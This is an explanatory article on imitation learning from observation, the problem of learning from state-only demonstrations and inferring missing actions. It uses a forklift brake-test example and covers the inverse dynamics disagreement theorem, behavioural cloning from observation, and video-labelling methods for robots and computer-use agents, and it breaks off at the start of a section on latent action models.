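# Imitation from observation: what a learner can recover about an expert's goals when it never sees the expert's actions

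## Learning from an expert whose actions are not recorded

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples of an expert doing it, without a hand-written measure of success. The expert may be a person, a robot or another program. The examples usually record both the situation the expert was in and the action the expert took. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019) gives the example of a person who moves a robot's arm through a task by hand while the robot logs its joint angles (the situation) and the torques on its joints (the action). In imitation from observation, the actions are not recorded. The learner gets only the joint angles, or a video of somebody doing the task, and must work out which actions would produce similar behavior.

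Imitation from observation is attractive because it can use videos, which are plentiful, whereas hardly anyone logs torques. But a learner can reproduce everything visible in a recording and still miss what the expert was trying to achieve or avoid. Whether more recordings would fix this depends on what the recordings leave out.

### Why the actions are missing

Video of a person moving does not record the muscle commands behind the movement. People who copy one another also see only the effects of the other person's control signals, as Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) point out in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*. Screen recordings leave out the actions too, although a computer could easily have logged the input. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, gathered about 70,000 hours of usable video of people playing the game Minecraft, without the key presses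 and mouse movements. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) extended the use of unlabelled video to general computer use. Ordinary text does include the actions, because a language model's action is simply the next word, as OpenAI remarked when it announced the Minecraft work.

In robotics, even a log of the human's actions might be of little use, because a hand differs from a gripper and a motor cannot execute muscle commands. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, states that human videos are not "action data" for robots. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*, add that images alone cannot fully determine the forces involved when a hand grasps an object. The difference in bodies is also an argument for ignoring actions. A slow robot cannot copy a fast one command for command, but it may be able to pass through similar states, and Burnwal,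 Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, count this as an advantage of learning from states alone.

How much the missing actions matter depends on the task. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State-as-Action*, had an operator steer a two-armed robot by remote control, and recorded both the operator's commands and the joint positions the robot reached. From the same demonstrations, they trained one controller on the commands and another on the positions. In a cable-insertion task, each controller lined up the plug with the socket in 77.1% of 35 trials, but the one trained on commands fully inserted the plug in 60.0% of trials and the one trained on positions in 25.7%. When the plug meets the socket, the arm nearly stops while the operator keeps pushing, so the push appears only in the commands. Both controllers succeeded in 80% of trials at moving a package, a task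 in which little resists the arm. The robot did not learn from video, so these figures do not directly measure imitation from observation, but they do show a case in which the recorded motion looks nearly complete yet lacks the push needed to finish the task.

### How the problem got its name

Roboticists worked on this problem well before it had a settled name. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had a robot arm learn to swing up a pendulum after watching a demonstration. Copying the motions was not enough, so the robot also learned a measure of success from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own attempts. The 2019 survey by Torabi and colleagues traces imitation from states alone to robotics papers of 2002, in which humanoid robots copied human movements such as reaching. In the same period, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit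 Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003, reposted in 2011) studied a learner that watches how a mentor moves from state to state without knowing the mentor's actions, and that need not share the mentor's goals.

Liu, Gupta and colleagues coined the present name in *Imitation from Observation* (2017), which describes robots that learned chores such as sweeping and ladling almonds from videos of a person. The 2018 paper by Torabi and colleagues adopted the name and called the learner's data state-only demonstrations. Other terms with much the same meaning are "learning from observation", "state-only imitation learning" and "implicit imitation", an earlier name that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis have gone back to in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025).

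### A forklift and a ceiling camera

Suppose a warehouse's managers want a self-driving forklift as safe as their most careful driver, the overseer. Their only record of how the overseer drives is a ceiling camera's log of the position of the overseer's forklift, taken several times a second.

Before moving off, the overseer presses the brake pedal to check that it holds, but the log shows only a stationary truck. On the way to the loading bay, the overseer takes a longer route although a shorter one is open. The log shows the detour but not the reason for it. The overseer never enters one of the aisles. Sometimes a colleague warns over the radio that somebody is on foot ahead, and the overseer stops and waits. The camera has no microphone, so the log shows the truck stopping with nothing in front of it.

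The *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next. For the truck, this includes its position, speed and load, whether the brakes work, and who is on foot nearby. An *action* is what the driver does at one step, such as turning the wheel or testing the brake. The *dynamics* are the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. A heavier truck has different dynamics because the same pressure on the pedal leads to a different next state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A *state-only demonstration* is a trajectory with the actions removed.

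A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. It fully describes how a driver behaves, but not what the driver is trying to achieve. A *reward* is a numerical function that represents that goal, for example by giving plus one for delivering a pallet and minus a thousand for hitting a colleague. Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a policy by trial and error, looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. It usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below one for each step of delay.

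The last term is less intuitive. An *occupancy measure* records how often a policy visits each state, with later steps discounted in the same way:

μ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

With γ = 0.9, a truck that spends its first two steps at the loading bay and never returns gives the bay an occupancy of 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. Occupancy can also be measured over pairs of state and action, or over transitions from one state to the next. The occupancy of a pair is μ(s, a) = μ(s) π(a | s), so dividing by μ(s) recovers the policy, and Burnwal and colleagues cite the theorem that each valid occupancy measure over pairs belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that matches the overseer's occupancy over pairs has therefore copied the overseer's policy, at least in the states the overseer visits. A state-only demonstration contains only states and transitions, whose occupancies can determine less about the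 policy.

### The part of the state that the camera misses

The ceiling camera records *observations*, the part of the state that a recording or sensor shows, rather than full states. In Liu and colleagues' formal statement of the problem, the expert acts on an underlying state, and the learner receives only observations that depend on that state, without the actions. Because the learner lacks both the full state and the actions, it is easy to blame the missing actions for problems caused by the incomplete state.

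If the warehouse logged every pedal and steering-wheel action, the log would show the overseer braking in an apparently empty aisle, which the position data had already suggested. It would not show the radio warning or the person it was about, because those are part of the state. The brake test, by contrast, could be detected without an action log if the recorded states included brake pressure.

In their survey, Torabi and colleagues treat camera images as partial information and a robot's readings of its own body as complete. They note that work on the control side of the problem typically assumes clean state data. A method that succeeds with a simulator's full state may still fail on video, and the missing actions may not be the cause.

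### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

*Behavioural cloning* treats imitation as supervised learning on the expert's state-action pairs. It adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over the data. The learner needs no trial and error, which is a considerable advantage for a four-tonne machine. However, errors compound, because a small mistake can lead the cloned policy to a state the expert never visited, where the data don't show what to do and the next mistake is worse. For example, the overseer never clips a rack, so no demonstration shows how to back away from one. Burnwal and colleagues note that a large enough set of demonstrations can fix this, though collecting that many takes more effort. Cloning also needs actions to fit, so if they weren't recorded, someone must first infer them from the change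 between one state and the next.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers the expert's reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Most algorithms alternate between guessing a reward and training a policy that does well on it, until the policy behaves much like the expert. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares cloning with inverse reinforcement learning on a driver's example routes through a city. Cloning learns which way the driver turned at each junction, whereas a reward that penalizes distance and traffic could be used to plan a trip between two addresses the driver never visited. In principle, the reward could also still apply if the dynamics changed, which is the hope behind *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement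 Learning* (2026).

The same behaviour can be optimal under many different rewards. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives this as the standard illustration. Ng and Russell recognised the problem from the start and used a heuristic to choose among the candidates, preferring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. The reward chosen this way may not be the expert's.

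### Policy, reward and reasons

A learner that watches the overseer might recover the policy, which would let it do what the overseer would do in each state. It might recover the reward, which would let it score a new route in a new warehouse as the overseer would. Or it might recover the overseer's reasons: what the overseer was trying to achieve or avoid, and why. A learner can recover one of these without recovering the next.

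*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can do about as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without knowing the expert's true reward. The method works from sequences of states and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as whether a car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. A policy's expected total reward is then the weighted sum of its feature totals, meaning how much of each feature it is expected to accumulate over time, with discounting. Provided that the vector of weights has length at most one, a learner whose feature totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's will also have an expected total reward within ε of the expert's, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm may never find the true reward.

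The guarantee covers only the features on the list. If the overseer cares whether the brakes are tested but no feature records this, the learner can match every sum and still drive off without testing them.

A reward function can also reproduce an expert's behavior without capturing the reasons for it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe most imitation as learning how an expert acts, and inverse reinforcement learning as asking why, but the reward it recovers may not answer that question. A large penalty on the forbidden aisle perfectly reproduces the overseer's avoidance of it, and the penalty is the same whether the floor there is weak, the insurer forbids entry or the overseer simply dislikes the place. If the floor is repaired, only the overseer who was avoiding a weak floor has reason to start using the aisle. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that the usual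 kind of reward function, which ignores history, cannot express some tasks at all.

A learner also does not have to achieve the three in order. *The Imitator Game* (2026), a robot benchmark, includes a test in which the demonstrator drives in a nail with a hammer and the robot has only a stone. A robot that drives in the nail with the stone achieves the demonstrator's purpose without reproducing the demonstrated motion.

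Even a complete log of actions would not record the expert's reasons. A person who steers a robot by joystick provides state-action pairs but, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, none of the decision-making behind them. *What People Almost Did* (2026), a paper on simulating societies with language models, describes a citizen who considers joining a protest, thinks about what an employer might do, and stays at home. In the data, this citizen looks the same as a neighbour who never thought of going. Similarly, an overseer who considers entering a forbidden aisle every morning and decides against it leaves the same track on a ceiling camera as one who has forgotten that the aisle exists.

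## What information the missing actions carried

If only one action could have taken the truck from one recorded state to the next, the learner can infer that action from the log, so leaving it out loses no information. If several actions could have done so, the learner cannot tell from the log which one the overseer chose. In *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) worked out exactly how much information a learner can lose this way.

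### Comparing actions and comparing transitions

Yang and colleagues measure the distance between learner and expert with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions p and q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence D(p ‖ q) measures how much p differs from q. For each example drawn from p, take the ratio of its probability under p to its probability under q; the divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) usually differ, and here the learner's distribution always comes first.

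A learner that has the expert's actions can compare its own occupancy measure over state-action pairs, μₗ(s, a), with the expert's, μₑ(s, a). Without actions, it can compare only the occupancies of transitions, μₗ(s, s′) and μₑ(s, s′). To connect the two comparisons, Yang and colleagues consider triples of state, action and next state, whose occupancy factors in two ways. One follows the order of events:

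μ(s, a, s′) = μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

If learner and expert share the same dynamics, P(s′ | s, a) is the same for both and cancels in the ratio. The divergence over triples therefore equals the divergence over state-action pairs. The other factorisation starts from the transition and asks which action produced it:

μ(s, a, s′) = μ(s, s′) μ(a | s, s′)

The factor μ(a | s, s′) is the *inverse dynamics model*, the probability that a given action lay behind a given transition. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s), so it depends on the driver's policy as well as on the truck. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergence over triples now splits into a part for the transitions and a part for the actions behind them, a step known as the chain rule for KL divergence. Equating the two results gives the theorem:

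D(μₗ(s, a) ‖ μₑ(s, a)) = D(μₗ(s, s′) ‖ μₑ(s, s′)) + D(μₗ(a | s, s′) ‖ μₑ(a | s, s′))

The last term is the *inverse dynamics disagreement*. It is the difference between the actions the learner and the expert use to make the same transition, averaged over the learner's transitions. Since it is never negative, a learner that matches the expert's state-action pairs also matches the expert's transitions, but it may still use different actions if it matches only the transitions.

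As a corollary, if each transition can come from only one action, the learner and expert must have used the same one, so the disagreement is zero and comparing transitions is as good as comparing actions. The disagreement is also zero if the learner happens to choose among interchangeable actions in the same proportions as the expert, but the states contain no information that would lead it to those proportions.

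The theorem assumes that the expert and the learner share the same dynamics. If the learner drives a heavier truck than the expert, P(s′ | s, a) no longer cancels and the equation gains another term. Some of the expert's transitions may also be impossible for the learner. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) criticises earlier methods for not fully dealing with this, and gives less weight to transitions that the robot cannot make.

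Transitions contain some of the information that the actions would have supplied. Burnwal and colleagues describe an expert that moves clockwise round a circle and a learner that moves anticlockwise. Both visit the same states equally often, so only the transitions differ. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with a small radio-controlled car. The one demonstration recorded the car's position and its velocity relative to its own body, and it took two successive readings to show the direction of travel.

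### The brake test in numbers

Suppose the brakes always work and the driver's only task is to move off. The driver can test the brake before releasing it or release it untested, and the truck will be in the same position at the next reading either way. The overseer tests the brake 90% of the time and the learner 50%.

Both drivers make the same transition every time, so the divergence over transitions is 0. The divergence over state-action pairs is

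0.5 log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

All of this divergence is inverse dynamics disagreement, because the learner's transitions match the overseer's exactly. The transitions of a learner that never tests the brake also match exactly, although its divergence from the overseer over state-action pairs is log(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats.

The size of the divergence is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. The disagreement is an average over all the learner's transitions, weighted by how often they occur. If moving off made up one step in a hundred and the learner copied the overseer perfectly in the other ninety-nine, the 0.51 nats would shrink to about 0.005. A brief morning safety check therefore has little effect on the divergence, even for a learner that has the action log. But if the overseer never skipped the test, the divergence would be infinite for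 any learner that sometimes did.

### Whether the disagreement explains worse performance

Yang and colleagues tested the theorem in a simulated maze, where the expert earned 100 points for reaching the target and lost 1 point for each move. They also added duplicates of every move, which had the same effect but lost the expert 5 points. They trained the expert by reinforcement learning on these points, which the learners never received.

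One learner used GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a learner to match the expert's state-action pairs. Another used GAIfO, which matches transitions instead. The third used Yang and colleagues' method, which adds two terms to GAIfO to reduce the disagreement.

| Versions of each move | GAIL | GAIfO | Yang and colleagues' method | Same route, version chosen at random |
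|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 86 |
| 2 | 70.4 | 55.7 | 65.0 | 58 |
| 4 | 68.7 | 48.3 | 56.0 | 44 |
| 11 | 69.0 | 28.3 | 49.0 | 35 |

With one version of each move, the methods did equally well, as the corollary predicts. With eleven versions, GAIfO fell about 41 points behind GAIL. A score of 86 implies a route of about 14 moves, and the last column gives the expected score of a learner that takes this route but picks a version of each move at random. GAIfO's scores are fairly close to those in the column, so it probably learned the route and lost most of its points through its choice of versions.

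That is good evidence for the theorem's explanation, with two reservations. GAIL also lost about 17 points as the number of versions grew, even though it had the expert's actions, so redundant moves make learning harder in other ways too. The gap also appeared in the scores only because the duplicates carried larger penalties. If every version had carried a 1-point penalty, GAIfO's choices could have differed from the expert's just as much without lowering its score.

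Yang and colleagues also ran six standard control tasks in simulation. In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, all three methods scored at or near the maximum of 200. With Ant, a four-legged walker, GAIL scored 5,509, GAIfO −1,415 and their own method 2,800, against the expert's 5,747. With HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, GAIL scored 6,279, GAIfO 3,955 and their own method 5,699. A variant of GAIfO that compared single states instead of transitions scored only 2,897 on HalfCheetah. These tasks had no deliberately added redundant moves, so it is less clear that the missing actions caused the gaps.

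### Whether more random actions would bring back the brake test

A learner cannot calculate the inverse dynamics disagreement because it does not know the expert's policy, so Yang and colleagues reduce an upper bound on it. They prove that once the transitions match, the disagreement is at most a constant minus the entropy of the learner's state-action occupancy, where *entropy* measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its possibilities. The method therefore rewards the learner for choosing its actions more randomly and for visiting a wider range of states. Both rewards helped on HalfCheetah. For example, the score was 4,883 without the reward for random actions and 5,343 to 5,526 with it.

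The constant replaces the only part of the formula that contains the expert's preferences. In the brake example the constant is −log 0.1, or 2.30. A learner that tests the brake 90% of the time, as the overseer does, has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the bound is 1.98 although the true disagreement is 0. A learner that tests half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which lowers the bound to 1.61 while the true disagreement rises to 0.51. Minimising the bound would therefore lead a learner that already matches the overseer to test the brake only half the time.

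More randomness would reduce disagreement from 2.30 to 0.51 for a learner that never tests the brake. It protects against a confident mistake but doesn't show which action is right.

Even the coin toss depends on there being just two actions. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) point out in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the entropy of actions spreads the choice evenly over all of them, however many lead to the same place. If there were nine ways to release the brake without testing it and one that included a test, the learner would test it only a tenth of the time. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent had to cross four rooms to a goal on the far left, and had many copies of the action "right". With enough copies, a standard algorithm that rewards random actions stayed near the start. Baram and colleagues instead rewarded variety in the next states,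 which in effect pools actions with the same result, and their agent reached the goal. But any split within a pool earns the same reward, so this method would give a forklift no reason to test its brake.

### Robots whose motion gives the action away

In *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration* (2020), Cheng, Liu and colleagues reply that for many robots the states already determine the actions. They start from a standard equation of motion:

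M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + G(q) = u

Here q stands for the positions of the joints, q̇ for their speeds and q̈ for their accelerations. M describes the robot's inertia, C the forces that arise from its own movement, G gravity, and u the forces or torques at the joints. The proof assumes that:

- learner and expert have the same dynamics;
- the dynamics are deterministic, so an action in a given state always leads to the same next state;
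- the robot obeys the equation, and the matrix M is invertible;
- the state is equivalent to the full set of joint positions and speeds;
- the action is u itself;
- the time step is so short that speeds and accelerations barely change within it.

Two successive states then show how much the speeds changed. Dividing that change by the time step gives the accelerations, and substituting these into the equation gives u. Only one action fits, up to a small error from the length of the step, so the disagreement is nearly zero.

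Cheng and colleagues extend the argument to robots with a little random noise, where any of a small range of neighbouring actions could explain each transition. If both policies' probabilities change only gradually from one action to the next, each policy assigns the actions in that range about equal probability, and the disagreement is again close to zero.

Their result requires only a unique action for each transition. They say this is much less than the corollary of Yang and colleagues requires, but it is the same condition. They contribute a physical reason why many robots meet it.

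In the experiments, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL on every task. It scored 3,252 to GAIL's 3,230 with Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 4,897 to 4,765 with a simulated humanoid. The researchers suspect that earlier gaps between the two methods came from unstable training and implementation details. When they stopped rescaling the networks' inputs, a large gap appeared on a walking task, although the demonstrations contained the same information.

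This seriously challenges Yang and colleagues' reading of the control tasks, but it is not decisive. On HalfCheetah, both methods reached only about two-thirds of the expert's score, whereas GAIL had slightly beaten the expert in the 2019 tests, so the methods may have drawn level partly because GAIL did badly. Cheng and colleagues also report no results for Ant, where the earlier gap was widest. The challenge does not affect the maze results, because the maze had two names for the same move rather than two different forces.

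The assumptions exclude most redundant actions. A log of the forklift's position does not fully describe its moving parts, which include the brake pedal. The extension to noisy robots does not help, because testing the brake is not a slight variation on releasing it untested, and the overseer strongly prefers one to the other. The equation also has no term for contact with other objects, such as the socket in the cable-insertion experiment by Li and colleagues.

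Standard benchmarks may therefore understate the value of recorded actions. For example, *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) tests its method on locomotion tasks with deterministic dynamics, where Cheng and colleagues expect the least loss from missing actions.

### What can still be identified

Han and colleagues accept that how much information the missing actions carried depends on the dynamics. If transitions are deterministic and invertible, they note, the learner can infer the action from the transition, and the recovered policy is unique. If two actions produce the same transition, the expert could have taken either, and a reward that depends only on transitions does not distinguish them. They add that inverse reinforcement learning is already ambiguous, since many rewards fit the same behaviour, and that missing actions only add to the ambiguity.

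The expert's rewards would be ambiguous even if the learner saw the expert's actions. The ambiguity about the policy, however, comes from the missing actions, because enough state-action pairs would have determined the policy in every state the expert visits.

Random dynamics, which Han and colleagues also name as a source of ambiguity, do not always hide the policy. Suppose a truck pulls away smoothly 80% of the time if the driver has tested the brake and 50% of the time if not. No single start shows whether the driver tested it. But if 77% of the overseer's starts are smooth, the overseer must test the brake 90% of the time, because 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. A learner with an identical truck could learn the 80% and 50% figures by driving it. So the corollary's condition of one action per transition is sufficient but not necessary. With enough data, the learner can recover the policy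 whenever no two different mixes of actions give the same odds for the next state.

### Actions that leave no trace

Recording more of the state solves the problem if each competing action then leads to a different next state, or at least if no two different mixes of the actions give the same odds of each next state. The extra information must be recorded from the expert. If only the learner's truck had a pressure gauge, the learner would have no expert readings to compare with its own.

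A check that finds nothing wrong is hard to detect because it may change only what the driver knows. Brake pressure would reveal the overseer's test if the log included a reading taken while the pedal was down. A failed check may also show up in the log. If the log recorded the condition of the brakes, it would show the overseer staying parked on a day when the brakes had failed, while a driver who skipped the test would set off. A log of several months without a brake failure would not show this difference.

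A learner that only watches the expert can't see effort that meets resistance and causes no movement. A person can hold a glass lightly or tightly without moving it, or tense opposing muscles while the arm stays still. Yang and colleagues mention robot hands with more joints than they need, in which countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. Force sensors would help recover this information, but a sharper camera wouldn't help much.

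Looking also does not change the warehouse. A glance over the shoulder before reversing does not affect the truck's position. If the log includes the direction of the overseer's head, the glance becomes a transition that the learner can copy, though the learner still would not know what the overseer was looking for.

Finally, an expert may be able to reach the same result in several ways. A computer user can save a file from a menu or with a keyboard shortcut, and a screen recording will often show the menu opening. If two keys trigger the same command, the screen looks identical, and only a log of key presses, which is a record of actions, would show which one was used. The choice of key rarely matters. The choice of method matters more if the overseer lifts heavy pallets with two gentle pulls on the lever instead of one hard pull, to spare the lifting chain. Both methods raise the pallet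 to the same height, but a state that included wear on the chain would distinguish them.

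## Filling in the missing actions

Once a learner has filled in the missing actions, it can treat the demonstration like one that included them. Researchers either train a model on recordings that include actions and use it to label the rest, or have a model invent its own labels for the changes between frames. With both methods, when several actions would fit, something besides the recording must determine which label is chosen.

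### Practising first, then labelling

Torabi and colleagues set out the basic recipe in 2018 and called it *behavioural cloning from observation*, or BCO. It relies on the fact that a learner always knows its own actions:

1. The learner acts at random and records each transition together with the action that caused it.
2. It trains an inverse dynamics model on these records.
3. It applies the model to the expert's states and labels each transition with the action that the model rates most probable.
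4. It clones a policy from the labelled demonstration, treating the labels as the expert's actions.

The learner does all its random practice before the demonstration, so it can practice once, in a safe place, and reuse the model for other tasks. This matters for self-driving cars, one of the paper's examples, because trial and error on city streets could endanger lives. To make the model reusable, Torabi and colleagues gave it only the part of the state that describes the learner's own body. For a simulated arm that had to touch a target, the model received the joint positions but not the target's position.

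"Behavioral Cloning from Observation" tested its method, BCO, on four simulated tasks against methods that had the expert's actions. In CartPole, BCO matched the expert after 1,000 steps of random practice. With the four-legged Ant, it did almost as well as GAIL after 500,000 steps. In driving a small car to a target point, BCO did worse than its rivals. However, GAIL took at least 40 times as many steps as BCO to reach the same performance.

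In an optional fifth step, the learner runs its new policy for a while, adds the results to its records, retrains the model and clones the expert's behavior again. This improved the scores on the harder tasks, probably because random actions rarely lead to the states that an expert visits.

### Whose habits the labels reflect

An inverse dynamics model learns the habits of whoever produced its training data as well as the dynamics of the environment. In BCO, the learner produces that data. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) points out that the action labels the model gives an expert's transitions therefore carry no general guarantee unless the training actions came from the expert, or the dynamics are deterministic and one-to-one. *MobILE* (2021) avoids the problem by learning a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action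 and is well defined regardless of who chooses the actions. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) still lists, among the assumptions of methods that rely on labelling, that different actions have different effects.

Suppose again that the forklift's brakes always work, so testing them doesn't change the log. The model's probability of a brake test on any of the overseer's starts is then the share of starts on which the learner tested the brakes during its random practice. If that share was 40%, BCO takes the more probable action, labels every start "no test", and produces a clone that never tests the brakes, although the overseer does so 90% of the time. If the learner had tested on 60% of its practice starts, the clone would always test. The overseer's behaviour affects neither result. The optional fifth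 step reinforces the error, because a clone that never tests the brakes adds more untested starts to the records.

With continuous controls, BCO can produce a label that matches nobody's behaviour, because it describes each control by a single bell curve. If the learner pressed the pedal fully on half its practice starts and left it alone on the other half, the curve is centred on a half-pressed pedal.

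Labelling can also lose information that the log does contain. In an earlier example, the truck pulled away smoothly 80% of the time after a brake test and 50% of the time without one, and the overseer's 77% of smooth starts implied a test on 90% of them. Suppose that the learner tested half the time in practice. Its model then gives a 62% probability of a test after a smooth start (0.8 / 1.3) and 29% after a rough one (0.2 / 0.7). If the learner draws labels at these odds, it concludes that the overseer tests on 54% of starts:

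0.77 × 62% + 0.23 × 29% ≈ 54%

Always choosing the more probable label, as BCO does, gives 77%. Both figures are wrong because the model labels each transition separately and its prior comes from the learner's own behavior.

The learner could correct this error by testing on 54% of its own starts, retraining the model on the new driving alone, and drawing new labels. Repeating this would raise the estimate to 58%, then 61%, and eventually 90%. But if the test has no observable effect, the estimate stays at its starting value.

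### Labels that come from the expert

The problem disappears if some of the expert's own actions are on record. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, consider a small set of recordings with actions and a much larger set without, all from the same expert. With unlimited unlabelled data, cloning from inferred labels yields the policy

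π(a | s) = Σ h(a | s, s′) v(s′ | s), summed over the next states s′.

Here v is the probability of each next state when the expert is in control, and h is the inverse dynamics model. The learner gets v from the unlabelled recordings and h from the labelled ones. If both are accurate, the sum is exactly the expert's policy, even where several actions fit a transition, because h reflects the expert's preferences among them. A few weeks of pedal data from the overseer's truck would be enough to reveal the habit of testing the brake. If the pedal data came from other drivers, h would describe their habits instead, although v would still describe the overseer's routes.

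A learner with labelled recordings could also clone them directly and ignore the rest. Morin and colleagues argue that learning to label the rest usually takes fewer labelled recordings, because the inverse dynamics model is simpler and less random than the expert's policy. The direction the truck has just turned can be inferred from two positions, whereas predicting which way the overseer will turn at a junction requires information about where the load is going and which aisles are busy. They also prove that, once v is accurate, the average KL divergence of the learned policy from the expert's is no larger than that of the learned inverse dynamics model from the true one.

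The learner can also skip the labelling, train a video model to predict the expert's next frame, and then use the inverse dynamics model to choose an action that leads to that frame. Morin and colleagues show that this gives the same policy in the limit. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that, in practice, the predicted frame may show something the learner's body cannot do.

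### From Minecraft to office software

Baker and colleagues applied labelling on a large scale in Minecraft in 2022. They trained an inverse dynamics model on contractors' games with recorded inputs, used it to label videos gathered online, and cloned a policy from the labelled videos. Because the model was trained on human play instead of BCO's random practice, its labels followed the contractors' habits where the video was ambiguous.

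Recent projects have applied the method to ordinary computer use. *VideoAgentTrek* used 154 hours of screen recordings with logged inputs to train a model that finds actions in a video. A second model fills in the details, such as where a click landed or what the person typed. Together they extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. *VideoAgentTrek* trained a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters on these steps and then on a smaller set of demonstrations annotated by people. The model completed 15.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer use, compared with 9.3% when trained on the annotated demonstrations alone.

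*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained a labelling model without human recordings. A program browsed live web pages, mostly at random but with a preference for common actions such as clicks, and logged about 600,000 transitions. The model trained on these transitions then labelled 53,125 tutorial videos. Training on the labelled videos raised the score of UI-TARS-1.5, a model built for computer use, from 27.3% to 31.1% on OSWorld-Verified. Training on the same videos labelled with an older method, TongUI, lowered the score to 23.8%. TongUI had labelled 72% of test actions correctly, against 92% for the new model, which suggests that training on inaccurate labels can be worse than no extra training.

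The accuracy of the labels varies a great deal with the type of action:

| Action | *VideoAgentTrek*: actions found | *VideoAgentTrek*: details judged right | Song and colleagues: type and details right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 80% | 74% | 93% |
| Click | 76% | 71% | 95% |
| Type text | 64% | 67% | 86% |
| Drag | 52% | 37% | no separate category |
| Press a single key | 8% | 36% | no such category |

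The last column is not directly comparable with the others. Song and colleagues tested their model on transitions from the same browsing program that produced its training data, and videos of people may well be harder.

*VideoAgentTrek* missed 92% of single key presses, which its researchers attribute to how little a key press changes on the screen. Song and colleagues' model has only six action labels: click, release, scroll, type, wait and move the pointer. When somebody in a tutorial saves a file with a keyboard shortcut, the model has to give the shortcut the wrong label. If that label is "wait", a policy trained on it will learn to wait at the point where the person saved the file.

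Even the "details judged right" may include wrong labels, because the reviewers accepted any action that would plausibly have produced the change on the screen. That test is sensible for training data, but it cannot detect a wrong choice between two actions with the same effect.

The largest project so far is FDM-1, a model that operates a computer through key presses and mouse movements. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how Standard Intelligence trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of video. Copying a passage changes almost nothing on the screen until the person pastes it, so the labelling model uses long stretches of video from both before and after each moment. It labels the most certain actions first and uses them as context for the rest. The model can therefore infer the copying from a later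 paste, but if the person never pastes the passage, the video may contain no evidence that they copied it.

In Standard Intelligence's tests, training on inferred labels worked better than training on the contractors' real inputs for hitting targets and manipulating interfaces. However, the contractors' data set was much smaller, so this does not mean that an inferred label is better than a true one. For typing and verbal memory, the model improved more slowly on inferred labels, which the company attributes to labelling errors.

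Later work has extended the idea. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) trains a screen-using agent both to infer the action between two screens and to predict the screen that follows an action. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) converts a video of a person into a synthetic video of a robot doing the same task. A model trained on remotely controlled robots then infers the robot's joint commands. The model is less accurate for the wrist, so the researchers use its commands only for the fingers and take the wrist's position from a reconstruction of the human hand. The resulting labels describe what a robot might have done, rather than the missing actions of the person in the video.

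### Inventing labels for the changes between frames

A *latent action model* learns from unlabelled video and needs real actions only at the end. Most current versions build on LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages.

In the first stage, two models train together. An inverse model h receives two successive frames, o and o′, and outputs a code z = h(o, o′), the *latent action*. A forward model f receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Training adjusts both models to reduce the prediction error:

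‖o′ − f(o, z)‖²

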